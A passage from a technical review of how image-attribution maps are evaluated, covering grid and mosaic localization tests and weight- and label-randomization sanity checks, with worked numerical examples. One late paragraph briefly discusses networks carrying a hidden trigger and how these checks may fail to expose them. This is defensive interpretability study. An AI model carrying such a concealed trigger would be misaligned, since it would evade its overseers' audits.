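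The grid avoids several problems of the pointing game on labelled objects. Nobody has to draw boxes, and large objects have no advantage because all the tiles are the same size. Always pointing at the middle of a 2 × 2 grid gains nothing, since the four tiles meet there. A program that marks the most noticeable object in every photograph, without using the classifier, would score only about 0.25.

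Grids are also easy to apply to new data. Miró-Nicolau, Moyà-Alcover and Arias-Duart (2026), in *Exploring SAIG Methods for an Objective Evaluation of XAI*, reviewed sixteen ways of building image tests with a known answer. They judged that only five could be used with a researcher's own images, and all five join images together.

### Focus mosaics and negative attributions

*Focus! Rating XAI Methods and Finding Biases* (Arias-Duart, Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues, 2021) introduces a close variant. Its 2 × 2 mosaics contain two photographs of the target class and two of other classes, in random positions. The Focus score is the share of positive attribution that falls on the two target tiles. If the tiles with totals of 6 and 2 in the example both showed bats, the score would be 0.8, but the chance level would be 0.5.

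Mosaics are meant to avoid the unnatural inputs that perturbation tests create. Each tile is an unaltered photograph, so only the borders between tiles differ from the kind of image the classifier normally handles. The mosaic experiments compared six explanation methods on three convolutional networks and four image collections. LRP and Grad-CAM did consistently well, while SmoothGrad and integrated gradients produced much the same map regardless of the class being explained.

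Arias-Duart and colleagues acknowledge that evidence for a class can also appear in photographs of other classes, and they use attribution on the wrong tiles to look for biases in the classifier. This is reasonable if researchers already trust the attribution method, but it conflicts with using the mosaics to decide which methods to trust, because the Focus score does not distinguish an error in the map from attribution that correctly shows what the model uses.

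Fresz, Loercher and Huber (2024), in *Classification Metrics for Image Explanations*, extended the mosaics to negative attributions, which are meant to mark evidence against the target class. They sort attribution into four totals, ignoring the minus signs when they add up the negative values:

| | Positive attribution | Negative attribution |
|---|---|---|
| On the target tiles | True positive (TP) | False negative (FN) |
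| On the other tiles | False positive (FP) | True negative (TN) |

The Focus score is then TP / (TP + FP), or precision. Other standard measures can be calculated from the same table, including specificity, TN / (TN + FP). Suppose a map puts +8 on the target tiles, and +2 and −0.2 on the others. Its precision is 0.8, but its specificity is 0.2 / 2.2, or about 0.09.

Fresz and colleagues found that maps from B-cos networks, which are designed so that their own calculations provide the explanation, had high precision but specificity close to zero, because they contained almost no negative values. This is not necessarily a fault, since a sports car may be irrelevant to the score for "tabby cat" without counting against it. A faithful map would then give the car zeros, which specificity ignores.

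No method did well on every measure. For mosaics drawn from all 1,000 ImageNet classes, Fresz and colleagues recommended LRP and SHAP, but even the highest average specificity on ResNet50, a convolutional network, was below 0.6.

### Whether the scores are reliable

A score is little help in choosing a method if the methods' ranking changes from one image to the next. Tomsett and colleagues proposed checking this with techniques from psychological testing, where researchers also lack a known right answer. Fresz and colleagues later applied two of these checks to their mosaics.

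Inter-rater reliability measures how well the rankings of attribution methods agree across mosaics, with each mosaic counted as one rater. It is computed as Krippendorff's α = 1 − Dₒ/Dₑ, where Dₒ is the observed disagreement and Dₑ is the disagreement expected by chance. Identical rankings give 1 and random rankings give about 0. For precision on ResNet50, α was 0.88 on mosaics of cats and sports cars and 0.71 on the ImageNet mosaics. On VGG11, a smaller convolutional network, it never reached 0.6. A ranking that is consistent across images for one network may therefore be much less consistent for another.

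Inter-method reliability is high when the mosaics that score low with one attribution method also score low with another. Fresz and colleagues measured it with rank correlations, most of which were below 0.8. The main exceptions came from mosaics of two similar breeds, the Bernese Mountain Dog and the Greater Swiss Mountain Dog, where some correlations were close to 1. Fresz and colleagues suggest that some methods fail on the same images in such cases. But the methods would also agree if the network used both dogs and each map correctly showed it.

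Reliability is necessary but not sufficient for a valid test. Fresz and colleagues point out that a method could get a perfect score on every mosaic by highlighting a single pixel in a target tile.

### Two dogs in one grid

The main flaw in ordinary grids is that a tile counted as wrong can still raise the score for the target class. *Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods* (Rao, Böhle and Schiele, 2022) gives an example with one breed of mountain dog in the top left tile and another in the bottom right. The network classifies each dog correctly on its own, but in the grid the second dog raises the score for the first dog's breed because the two share features.

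This can happen because the network processes the whole grid as one image. It computes evidence for each class at every position, then pools it into a single score per class, so fur in any tile can add to the score for a furry breed. Selecting confidently classified photographs does not prevent this, because a confidence of 99% means only that the correct breed's score is far above the others. The photograph can still contain evidence for other breeds.

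Suppose the tile with a total of 2 in the earlier example contains the second dog, and that this dog did contribute 2 to the first dog's score. The map that correctly shows this contribution gets 0.6. A map that wrongly gave the second dog zero would get 6 / 8 = 0.75, so the less faithful map would rank higher.

Rao and colleagues examined the worst-scoring maps to see what had gone wrong. The tiles always occupy the same positions, so the researchers could sort the maps by score and average them in groups instead of picking a few examples by eye. In many of the low-scoring cases, gradient times input and Grad-CAM highlighted features in other tiles that the network might well have used. Without better ground truth, the researchers could not tell whether these maps were wrong.

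### Disconnecting the tiles

The solution, called DiFull, changes the network so that the other tiles cannot affect the answer. It passes each tile through the convolutional layers separately and gives each tile its own classification head, the final part of the network, which turns features into class scores. The score for the dog in the top left then depends only on that tile, so any attribution elsewhere must be wrong.

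This is model-level ground truth, because it follows from how the altered network computes its output. DiFull also avoids the artificial patches of perturbation tests, because it removes the connection and leaves the photographs intact.

Rao and colleagues also put photographs of the same class in the top left and bottom right tiles. The classification head for the top left tile receives no input from the bottom right, so a faithful map for that head must leave the bottom right photograph unmarked. A method that highlights everything resembling the class will mark both.

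A less strict version, DiPart, gives each tile its own head but leaves the convolutional layers connected, so a position near the edge of one tile also responds to pixels in the next. Rao and colleagues consider DiPart closer to a normal network, and its results were very similar to DiFull's.

They tested VGG11 and ResNet18, two convolutional networks trained on ImageNet, with 2 × 2 grids of photographs that the network had classified with a confidence of at least 0.99. For each method, they computed 2,000 maps in each of the three settings. The main results were:

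- Gradient-based methods, including integrated gradients, were nearly perfect on DiFull. On the ordinary grid, their pixel-level maps put positive attribution outside the correct tile almost as often as inside it.
- Occlusion also did well on DiFull, because covering a disconnected tile cannot change the score.
- RISE, which covers many random parts of the image at once, did poorly in every setting. A pixel in a disconnected tile can get credit because it happened to be visible at the same time as pixels that mattered.
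- Grad-CAM did well on the ordinary grid when applied to the last convolutional layer, but on DiFull it marked both copies of the repeated class.

The gradient methods' success on DiFull is weak evidence for them, because the test is much better at exposing bad methods than at confirming good ones. The gradient with respect to a disconnected pixel is exactly zero, so these methods pass almost automatically. A method that assigned random positive scores to every pixel with a nonzero gradient would also pass, even though its map wouldn't show which parts of the tile mattered.

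Grad-CAM's error comes from averaging the gradient over the whole grid. Suppose the activation map for a learned pattern, such as a dog's snout, has one cell per tile. The activation is 4 in both dog tiles and 0 in the others, and the gradient is 1 in the top left cell and 0 elsewhere. The average gradient is 0.25, so Grad-CAM gives both dogs 0.25 × 4 = 1. Layer-CAM, a variant, avoids this error by multiplying the gradient by the activation in each cell separately, which gives 4 for the top left dog and 0 for the other.

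Grad-CAM does not necessarily make the same error on the original ResNet18. That network averages its last grid of activations before classifying, so the gradient for each pattern is the same in every cell, and Grad-CAM loses nothing by averaging it. DiFull makes the gradient differ between cells, and Grad-CAM ignores those differences. This limitation matters only for networks, or layers, in which the same pattern has different effects at different positions.

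### Comparing methods at the same layer

Grad-CAM's good results on the ordinary grid also need careful interpretation, because Grad-CAM has an easier task than integrated gradients. It usually explains only the step from the last convolutional layer to the class score, and features in that layer already respond to things like snouts and wheels. Integrated gradients usually traces the score back to the pixels.

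To make the comparison fair, Rao and colleagues split the network into two parts, f(x) = f_explain(f_pre(x)). They treated f_pre as fixed preprocessing and used each method to explain only f_explain. By moving the split, they could apply every method at the input, a middle layer and the last convolutional layer.

Integrated gradients and gradient times input did about as well as Grad-CAM at the last layer. Grad-CAM's typical score on VGG11 fell below the chance level of 0.25 at the input. Much of the apparent difference between the methods came from the layers at which people normally use them. *Playing the Network Backward* found a related effect with labelled objects, where the leading methods performed more similarly once their maps had the same resolution.

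Rao and colleagues then found that blurring pixel-level maps could give them much of the last layer's performance. On VGG11, heavily blurred integrated gradients at the input scored higher than Grad-CAM at the last layer. Blurring can raise the score by letting positive and negative attributions cancel. Suppose four pixels in the correct tile have attributions of 5, −3, 4 and −2, and four pixels in another tile have 4, −4, 5 and −5. The positive values add up to 9 in each tile, so the score is 0.5. If blurring averages the values within each tile, the correct tile keeps a total of 4 and the other tile cancels to zero, which raises the score to 1.

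An unblurred map can therefore score low because its negative values are discarded, even when the total attribution in each tile is sensible. Rao and colleagues also measured whether blurring increased agreement between the methods on which grids were difficult. The table shows the rank correlation between the scores of blurred maps at the input and Grad-CAM's scores at the last layer. Each tile is 224 pixels wide.

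| Width of the blur (pixels) | Integrated gradients, VGG11 | Integrated gradients, ResNet18 | Gradient times input, VGG11 | Gradient times input, ResNet18 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.34 | 0.18 | 0.27 | 0.14 |
| 33 | 0.69 | 0.40 | 0.43 | 0.17 |
| 129 | 0.80 | 0.63 | 0.44 | 0.13 |
| 257 | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.34 | 0.05 |

Blurring barely improved gradient times input on ResNet18. Rao and colleagues blame batch normalization, which recentres values inside the network around zero and so scrambles which contributions are positive. When they added it to VGG11, blurring stopped helping there too. The same attribution method can therefore do well or badly depending on the network's design.

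The researchers extended the study to seven convolutional networks in *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations* (Rao, Böhle and Schiele, 2023). The pattern across layers held for all seven. They also added LRP, one version of which beat every other method at every layer. That version passes relevance backward only through positive contributions, which probably helps it on a test that counts only positive attribution. LRP's results depended heavily on the choice of rule.

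LRP can also give different maps for two networks that compute the same function in different ways. Rao and colleagues note that someone could exploit this by building an equivalent network in which LRP assigns relevance to the disconnected tiles. A good DiFull score for LRP therefore depends on how the network is written as well as on the function it computes.

### Grids on vision transformers

These studies used convolutional networks, but researchers now also run the grid test on vision transformers, which divide an image into patches and exchange information between all of them. *DAVE* (Wróbel, Gairola and colleagues, 2026) uses 500 image grids, each 2 × 2, to evaluate a new attribution method for these models. The method keeps only part of the gradient and averages it over slightly rotated, shifted and noisy copies of the image.

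They also measured the mass share inside ordinary object boxes. The table shows the results of both tests, in percent, for ViT-B/16 and DINO, a model with the same design that learned its features from unlabelled images. LeGrad, AttnLRP and Chefer-LRP are earlier methods designed for transformers.

| Method | Grid, ViT-B/16 | Object box, ViT-B/16 | Grid, DINO | Object box, DINO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
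| Integrated gradients | 39.9 | 58.5 | 37.0 | 72.2 |
| LeGrad | 47.7 | 80.1 | 29.0 | 82.3 |
| AttnLRP | 58.4 | 60.8 | 37.5 | 76.0 |
| Chefer-LRP | 55.0 | 80.8 | 50.0 | 81.6 |
| DAVE | 60.2 | 78.6 | 51.3 | 83.4 |

LeGrad's results on DINO depended heavily on the test. It had the second-highest score on object boxes but was barely above the 25% chance level on the grid. A method that highlights objects regardless of the class it is explaining would produce this combination. On ViT-B/16, LeGrad scored 19 points higher than AttnLRP on boxes but almost 11 points lower on grids.

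DAVE had the highest grid score on all four standard transformers that Wróbel and colleagues tested, but they used ordinary grids, in which every tile can influence every score. The problem of the two dogs therefore remains, and it may be worse in transformers because their patches exchange information throughout the network. DAVE's high score could mean that its maps are more faithful than the others, or that they leave out real influence from neighbouring tiles.

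No attribution method is clearly best across the wider results either. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues found that the best-performing method varied across the sixteen kinds of test in their review, and they suggest that performance depends on the model and the data.

### Errors inside the correct tile

Rao and colleagues acknowledge that even DiFull cannot check where a map puts its attribution within the correct tile. In a grid containing the husky photograph, the snow and the muzzle share a tile. If the classifier relies on the snow, a map that highlights only the muzzle still gets a perfect score. Fresz and colleagues raise the same problem for mosaics when all images of a class have a distinctive background.

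Grids therefore neither penalize nor reward a method for revealing a shortcut. An auditor looking for an unexpected cue needs to know which part of a photograph the model used, but a grid can only confirm that the method highlighted the right photograph.

DiFull also tests only whether a map highlights something that could not have mattered. It does not detect the opposite error, giving a score near zero to something that did matter, as long as the map highlights anything else in the tile.

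The evidence is also limited because Rao and colleagues used only images that the network classified with near certainty, whereas people often want explanations for mistakes and borderline decisions. DiFull's guarantee holds only for the altered network. The network that people actually use combines information from different parts of an image, and the test cannot show whether a method describes these interactions correctly.

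## Randomization checks on weights and labels

Localization tests need to be paired with a test of whether an attribution map depends on the model at all, because a map can score well without using the model. For example, an edge detector marks sharp changes in brightness and uses no training data or classifier. On a photograph of a bird against the sky, it outlines the bird, and that outline would do well in the pointing game as an attribution map for the class "bird".

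In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) placed the output of an edge detector beside attribution maps for Inception v3, a convolutional network trained on ImageNet. The two looked strikingly similar, especially when the maps came from guided backpropagation. This creates a risk of confirmation bias, because someone who knows that the answer is "bird" will easily assume that the network based its answer on the bird's edges.

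Adebayo and colleagues proposed randomizing the model's weights and measuring how much the saliency maps change. If a map stays the same after randomization erases everything the network learned, it cannot be showing what the network learned.

### How the two checks work

The first check randomizes the weights:

1. Compute the map for an image using the trained network.
2. Replace the weights of the top layer, the one nearest the output, with random numbers, and compute the map for the same image again.
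3. Randomize the next layer down as well, and continue until no trained weights remain.
4. At every stage, measure how similar the new map is to the original.

This is the cascading version, which took 17 stages on Inception v3. Another version randomizes a single layer and leaves the others trained, which shows how much the map depends on that layer.

The second check randomizes the labels:

1. Shuffle the labels of the training images, so that they no longer match what the images show.
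2. Train a network of the same design on the shuffled data until it gets more than 95% of the training images right. It can do so only by memorizing them, and on new images it does no better than guessing.
3. Compute maps for the same test images from this network and from one trained on the true labels, and compare them.

Adebayo and colleagues give the example of CT scans with randomly assigned diagnoses. If the maps did not change, they could not explain how the scans relate to the correct diagnoses. The researchers ran this check on small networks trained on MNIST (handwritten digits) and Fashion MNIST (pictures of clothing).

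They compared maps using three kinds of measure, each of which gives 1 for identical maps:

- Spearman rank correlation compares the order of the pixels from the lowest score to the highest.
- The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares the brightness, contrast and pattern of small patches.
- The HOG measure summarizes the directions of the edges in each part of a map (a "histogram of oriented gradients") and correlates the two summaries.

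"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" reports the rank correlation between saliency maps before and after randomization, both with the original signs and with absolute values. The choice can greatly change the result. Suppose four pixels score 4, −3, 2 and −1 before randomization, and 4, 3, −2 and −1 afterwards. The rank correlation is 1 for the absolute values, which haven't changed, but 0.2 for the signed scores.

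### What passed and what failed

| Method | Random weights | Shuffled labels |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Map changes | Map changes |
| Grad-CAM | Map changes | Map changes and becomes more disconnected |
| Guided backpropagation | Map stays almost the same | Map changes, but still marks most of the digit |
| Integrated gradients, gradient times input | Outline stays, signs change | Digit stays visible, signs change |

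Adebayo and colleagues concluded that the gradient and Grad-CAM pass, while guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM fail. Guided Grad-CAM multiplies the guided backpropagation map by the Grad-CAM map pixel by pixel. The maps from both guided methods barely changed on any network or dataset, even after every weight had been randomized.

The measures did not always match these verdicts. On Inception v3, Grad-CAM's SSIM scores were among the highest, close to those of the two guided methods. A researcher using only SSIM might have concluded that all three methods failed the check.

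Integrated gradients gave the most ambiguous result. In its attribution map for one photograph of a junco (a small bird), the bird's shape remained visible after several blocks of the network were randomized, and the absolute rank correlation, SSIM and HOG scores stayed high. But the signed rank correlation dropped to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized.

The outline of an MNIST digit stays visible after the weights are randomized because integrated gradients and gradient times input both multiply by the input. The background pixels are zero, so their attribution is zero whatever the weights are, and the remaining pixels have the shape of the digit. Randomizing the weights mainly changes which of those pixels get positive attribution and which get negative.

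Sundararajan and Taly, two of the inventors of integrated gradients, replied that their method passes if the signs of the attributions are kept. This defends the numerical attributions well, since the sign is part of the method's output. But many people display only absolute values, and Adebayo and colleagues are right that an analyst judging by eye could mistake the map of a network trained on random labels for a real explanation.

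They also showed how an untrained network can produce outlines. Their example slides a single filter over the image, then applies a ReLU and sums the results. A one-dimensional version has six pixels with brightness 4, 4, 4, 1, 1 and 1, and a filter that computes twice each pixel minus three times the next one. The five results are −4, −4, 5, −1 and −1, and the ReLU keeps only the 5. The gradient of the output with respect to the six pixels is therefore 0, 0, 2, −3, 0 and 0, which is nonzero only at the two pixels on either side of the edge.

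This filter finds edges even though it wasn't trained to. In a uniform area, neighbouring pixels switch the same ReLUs on or off and so get the same gradient, while pixels at an edge get a different one. Adebayo and colleagues suggest that something similar may happen in networks with many layers.

### Images with a single object

Yona and Greenfeld (2021) argue in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* that these results may reflect the choice of images. A trained network uses the digit in an MNIST image because it determines the label, and a random network also responds to the digit because the image contains nothing else. A faithful method could highlight the digit in both cases, so we can't judge the method from the similarity between the maps. Many ImageNet photographs also contain one centred object.

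They describe this as confounding, a term from causal inference for a common cause that distorts a comparison. The task determines both what the trained model has learned and which images the researchers use to test the method. To separate these effects, they compare trained and random models across several tasks t:

Λ(x) = Σₜ (S(x; Mₜ) − S(x; M′)) × Pr(t | x)

Here S(x; Mₜ) is the map of image x for a model trained on task t, S(x; M′) is the map for a random model, and Pr(t | x) is the probability that the image came from task t. The original check uses only ordinary tasks. A method depends on the model if the difference between the two maps is large on any task the image could have come from.

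Yona and Greenfeld then designed tasks for which a trained model and a random one should use different parts of the image:

- In the first task, they deleted the bottom half of a random half of the MNIST digits and trained a network to tell whole digits from halved ones.
- In the second, they added a rectangle, an empty circle or nothing to each digit. They trained one network to name the digit and another to name the addition, and both reached 99% accuracy.
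- In the third, they joined two small ImageNet photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon. Only one photograph in each pair determined the label, and the network reached about 77% accuracy.

Guided backpropagation passed on all three. For the espresso and the baboon, its maps marked both photographs when the network was random or not yet trained on the pairs, but only the espresso once a network had learned the task. The plain gradient also passed, so the check gave no reason to prefer either method.

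This refutes the broad claim that guided backpropagation ignores the model. The evidence is mainly example maps compared by eye, but the shift from two marked photographs to one is hard to explain if the method ignores the model. The same argument weakens the label check on MNIST, because a network must still use the digits to memorize random labels.

The original result still matters for ordinary photographs. Even if guided backpropagation correctly highlights the bird for both the trained and the random network, an analyst learns nothing from the highlight about what training did. Yona and Greenfeld conclude that the check may be too weak to separate good methods from bad ones.

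### Noise passes almost perfectly

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, found a more basic problem with the scoring. The check rewards low similarity between maps, so unrelated noise scores best.

For two maps A and B, the SSIM of a patch is

(2μ_A μ_B + C₁) / (μ_A² + μ_B² + C₁) × (2σ_AB + C₂) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C₂)

where μ_A and μ_B are the average scores in the patch, σ_A² and σ_B² are their variances, and σ_AB is their covariance, which measures whether the two maps rise and fall together. C₁ and C₂ are small constants. Binder and colleagues proved that, if the averages are fixed and the expected covariance is not negative, maps with zero covariance minimize the expected absolute value of SSIM. They also gave an upper bound for this minimum:

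C₂ / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C₂)

If both variances are 0.04 and C₂ is 0.0009, the bound is 0.0009 / 0.0809, or about 0.011. An unchanged map would score 1. If the maps had the same average and a correlation of 0.5, the covariance would be 0.02 and the score would be 0.0409 / 0.0809, or about 0.51.

A program that ignored both the image and the network and drew new random numbers each time would therefore get an almost perfect score. Noise can also raise the scores of real methods. In deep ReLU networks, the gradient varies so sharply between neighbouring pixels that it resembles noise. When the gradient map changes completely after randomization, part of the change may come from this noise, and the score doesn't show how much.

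Rescaling the maps does not solve the problem, and Binder and colleagues found comparable weaknesses in several other similarity measures. The check can still identify a method whose maps never change. But if two methods' maps both change, the method whose maps change more may just be noisier.

### Why a faithful map should partly survive

Cascading randomization starts at the top layer, so the lower layers keep their trained weights for most of the procedure. Binder and colleagues write the network as f(x) = g(φ(x)), where φ is the lower part and g is the upper part, which is randomized. If φ does not respond to a pixel, no choice of g can make the output depend on it. A faithful map must therefore give that pixel a score of zero before and after randomization.

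They demonstrated this on VGG-16, a convolutional network, by randomizing every layer above the twelfth and computing LRP maps. The surface of a lake and areas of grass still had low relevance in the maps, while the outlines of a fish and a person's fingers still stood out. The unrandomized lower layers already responded weakly to smooth surfaces.

Strong signals also tend to pass through randomized layers. Suppose a neuron receives input from two equally large groups of units, one with activations ten times as large as the other's. If the weights are random and centred on zero, and the strong group raises the neuron's input, the weak group raises it more only about 3% of the time. Regions that strongly activate the lower layers are therefore likely to dominate the output even when the upper layers are random, and a faithful map should still highlight them.

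Some networks, such as ResNets, preserve even more because they have skip connections, which copy a layer's input and add it to the layer's output, so part of the signal never passes through the randomized weights. When Binder and colleagues randomized one layer of ResNet-34, the network's scores for the 1,000 ImageNet classes remained clearly correlated with the originals. The LRP map also hardly changed, as a faithful map should when the output has hardly changed.

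A map can therefore change too much. If half of the computation survives randomization, a map that looks completely different fails to reflect the surviving half. Binder and colleagues suggest measuring only the changes that the network's surviving parts do not prevent, for example by leaving out what passes through skip connections, but they concede that this is hard to define for networks in general.

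Their argument justifies some similarity between maps when only part of the network is randomized. It is a much weaker defense of guided backpropagation, whose maps in the 2018 experiments stayed almost the same after every layer was randomized. A random network can still respond to edges, so some resemblance is reasonable even then, but a trained network and an untrained one should not give nearly identical explanations.

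### The conflict with occlusion tests

Binder and colleagues began their investigation because randomization and perturbation tests ranked attribution methods in opposite orders. Guided backpropagation did much worse than the gradient, gradient times input and integrated gradients on the randomization check, but it and several versions of LRP did much better than those three methods on an occlusion test.

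The occlusion test replaced the 30 highest-attribution regions with the same regions from a blurred copy of the image and measured how far the class score fell. The experiments used 1,000 ImageNet photographs and three convolutional networks.

Binder and colleagues give more weight to the occlusion test because it examines the trained network that people want to understand. Top-down randomization replaces that network with one that nobody would use. They acknowledge that occlusion creates unnatural images and that the result depends on what fills the occluded regions.

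The choice of filling may matter a great deal here. Blurring preserves a region's colours but removes its texture and edges, which guided backpropagation tends to highlight. An edge detector would also choose the regions where blurring changes the picture most, so it might do well on this test without using the network. The result is evidence that the highlighted regions affect the class score, but it cannot show that the method used the network to find them.

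A map's dependence on the weights and its accuracy in marking important pixels are different properties, so tests of the two can disagree. Because important pixels usually lie on edges, a map that highlights edges can mark pixels that matter to the output and still look the same for an untrained network. Another map can depend heavily on the weights but be too noisy to rank the pixels well. Binder and colleagues recommend using randomization only as a binary test of whether a map responds to the weights, and not to rank methods that pass.

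### Revised versions of the weight check

Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, proposed two replacements that address these objections and added both to the Quantus software library.

The smooth version reduces noise by averaging each network's maps over 50 slightly noisy copies of the image before comparing the original network's map with the randomized network's. It also randomizes the layers from the bottom up, so that trained lower layers do not keep passing strong signals upward.

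As expected, averaging made the gradient and SmoothGrad look considerably less sensitive to randomization, while guided backpropagation hardly changed. But the largest gap in SSIM between any two methods shrank only from about 0.38 to 0.34 on VGG-16, and from 0.50 to 0.46 on ResNet-18. The noise that averaging removes therefore accounts for only a small part of the difference between methods.

The efficient version does not compare the maps directly. It measures whether the map becomes more disordered once the entire network is random:

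(ξ(ê) − ξ(e)) / ξ(e)

Here e is the original map, ê is the map after randomization, and ξ is the entropy of a histogram of a map's scores, which is higher when the scores are spread over more values. If the original scores fall equally into two bins and the scores after randomization fall equally into four, the entropy doubles and the result is 1.

This handles both of the earlier failures. An edge detector produces the same map each time, so its result is 0. A program that draws random numbers produces different maps, but they are equally disordered, so its result is also close to 0. In experiments by Hedström and colleagues, random attributions consistently scored lower on the efficient version than on the original check.

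The new score, however, is computed from a histogram, which counts how many pixels have each attribution value but doesn't record where they are. If randomization moved all the attribution from a dog to the grass without changing the values, the score would still be 0. This may be one reason why Grad-CAM, SmoothGrad and a version of LRP scored slightly below random attributions in some settings.

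The revision also changed the ranking of real methods. Guided backpropagation ranked above the gradient and SmoothGrad, the opposite of what Adebayo and colleagues had found. No method was best on all four combinations of network and dataset.

Hedström and colleagues then measured how reliable these tests are. A reliable test should give stable results when the images or weights are slightly noisy, and different results when the disturbance is severe. They combined both requirements into a score from 0 to 1 and computed it for sixteen combinations of network, dataset and group of explanation methods. The efficient version scored highest in nine and the smooth version in seven, so the original check never came first. However, many of the differences were small, and the best score was only 0.74.

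Hedström and colleagues count every method they tested as passing the binary test, including guided backpropagation, because all the methods' explanations changed to some degree when the weights were randomized. Adebayo and colleagues had judged that guided backpropagation failed because its explanations changed too little, so even a yes-or-no verdict depends on how much change the researcher requires.

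*Playing the Network Backward* offers a different repair, which compares the calculations that produce the maps. It treats backward attribution as a set of weighted paths from the output to the pixels, and measures the Hellinger distance between the paths in two networks:

H = √(1 − Σ √(p × q))

The sum runs over all paths, and p and q are a path's probabilities in the two networks. H is 0 if the probabilities are identical and 1 if the networks share no paths.

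Suppose two paths lead to the same pixel. The trained network sends 80% of the attribution along the first and 20% along the second, and the randomized network does the reverse. The pixel's total is the same in both cases, so the map does not change, but H is √(1 − 0.8), or about 0.45.

On ViT-B/16, the maps from the paper's basic version of LRP before and after full randomization had an absolute rank correlation of 0.454, the highest of any method tested. Measured by Hellinger distance, however, the calculation behind the maps changed about as much as the calculations of two completely random networks differ from each other. The calculation contained information about the weights, but some of it was lost when the paths were added up into one score per pixel. The paper accepts that the map still fails the randomization check, which is the right conclusion for anyone who sees only the map.

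### Object detectors

The 2018 experiments used classifiers, which assign one label to a whole image. Object detectors draw boxes around objects and label each one. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors*, Padmanabhan, Plöger and colleagues (2023) ran the checks on three detectors: Faster R-CNN, SSD and EfficientDet-D0. They used guided backpropagation and integrated gradients, with and without SmoothGrad, to explain both the object labels and the box positions.

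They scored each combination of detector and explanation method on six visual criteria, such as whether the map from the randomized detector looked like an edge map and whether its texture had changed. All four methods scored 7 on EfficientDet-D0 and 5 on SSD. On Faster R-CNN, both versions of integrated gradients scored 5, but both versions of guided backpropagation scored only 1. The scores came from just 15 sampled detections, but they suggest the result depends at least as much on the detector as on the explanation method.

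Guided backpropagation succeeds on EfficientDet-D0 because the detector has no ReLUs. The method differs from the gradient only in how it treats ReLUs, so here the two are identical. A general claim that guided backpropagation fails would be wrong for a network without ReLUs.

SSIM had another weakness with Faster R-CNN. The randomized model produced a checkerboard pattern, and SSIM stayed high because the patterns looked alike even when they had shifted across the image. The paper concludes that all the methods pass, but the captions beside some of the example maps describe Faster R-CNN as failing. The test has no fixed threshold, so the same maps can be judged as passing or failing.

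### Recent use beside localization scores

Researchers still run the weight check to rule out maps that merely look right. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) uses it for this reason on a new image classifier, and reports rank and ordinary (Pearson) correlations. The Pearson correlation between the original and randomized maps was higher than the rank correlation.

Other papers found much larger disagreements between similarity measures. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) tested the SplitLRP method by randomizing the last three layers of VGG-16. The maps barely changed according to HOG similarity (about 0.99) and rank correlation (about 1.00), but SSIM was only about 0.45 to 0.56. The paper cites the criticisms by Binder and colleagues and treats the check as one diagnostic among several.

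*qZACH-ViT* (2026) describes a transformer that produces an attribution map as part of its calculation. Its results show that cosine similarity, a popular measure, can miss large changes in these maps. After full randomization, the cosine similarity between the old and new maps was still 0.963, but the rank correlation between image patches had become negative, and the overlap between the top tenth of patches was 0.109, close to the 0.10 expected by chance.

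Cosine similarity can be this high because all the scores are positive and vary little. If three patches score 6, 5 and 4 before randomization and 4, 5 and 6 afterwards, their order has reversed, but the cosine similarity is still 73 / 77, or about 0.95.

Some papers still judge the result of a randomization check by eye. *Consistent Evidence, Robust Recognition* (2026) trains image classifiers so that their attribution maps stay consistent when an image is rotated or otherwise transformed. On ViT-B/16, this training raised the pointing-game score for one attribution method from 82.4% to 89.1%. The paper also reports that randomizing the network visibly changed the maps from a second method. This supports the paper's modest conclusion that those maps depend on the weights, but it doesn't show that the first method's better-placed maps are more faithful.

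The checks are most useful when they change how researchers interpret a localization score. *FedXCrop* (Saini and Manikandan, 2026) compared SmoothGrad with Grad-CAM on a network trained to recognize crop diseases. SmoothGrad scored higher on the pointing game because it pointed to diseased tissue more often. But after the researchers randomized the top layers, SmoothGrad's maps still had a correlation of 0.75 to 0.81 with the originals, while Grad-CAM's correlation had dropped to 0.39 once the final classification layer was random.

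Some of SmoothGrad's similarity may be legitimate, since the lower layers were still intact. Saini and Manikandan still conclude that its maps depend substantially on image structure, and they advise considering this when interpreting its localization scores. A diseased spot is often a visible mark on an otherwise even leaf, so a method that responds to image structure could find it without showing what the classifier used.

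Sensitivity to the weights and agreement with human outlines can also vary separately. *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality* (Cedro and Chlebus, 2026) tested five attribution methods on eleven networks and three image datasets. Pretrained networks produced maps that depended more on the learned weights but did not consistently match the annotated regions better. The extra dependence could reflect learning about features outside those regions, so the lack of improvement is not evidence against the maps.

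### What a pass and a fail justify

Failing the check is more informative than passing it, provided that the researchers randomized every layer, kept the signs of the attributions if they carry meaning, and used more than one similarity measure. If the map barely changes under these conditions, it cannot be used to distinguish a trained network from an untrained one on that kind of image, so it should not be taken as evidence of what the network has learned.

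Failing a randomization check is a reason to reject a method for a particular use, but not necessarily for every network and task. For example, guided backpropagation maps changed too little on ordinary ImageNet photographs but clearly responded to training on pairs of photographs. A failed check also doesn't prove that the highlighted pixels were unimportant. The network may use the edges of a bird that the map highlights, but the map would have looked much the same if it did not.

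A pass shows only that the map changes when the weights or labels do. Sarpong and Commey note that a method can pass both checks and still be uninformative. Adding a localization test does not rule this out. Without using the classifier at all, a program could find the most noticeable object in a photograph, give each of the object's pixels a random positive or negative score, and give the background zero. Its signed maps would be uncorrelated from one run to the next, so it would pass a randomization check based on signed correlation. All its positive attribution would lie on the object, so it would also get a perfect mass share and a hit in the pointing game.

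The checks are also too coarse for someone looking for dangerous behaviour. Randomizing all the weights destroys everything a network has learned, and most methods' maps change at least a little when that happens. But a network with a hidden trigger may behave exactly like a harmless one on almost every input, and a method whose maps change under full randomization could still give the same map for both networks. A more relevant test would compare two working networks, only one of which uses the suspicious cue.

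## Planting a known feature in the training data

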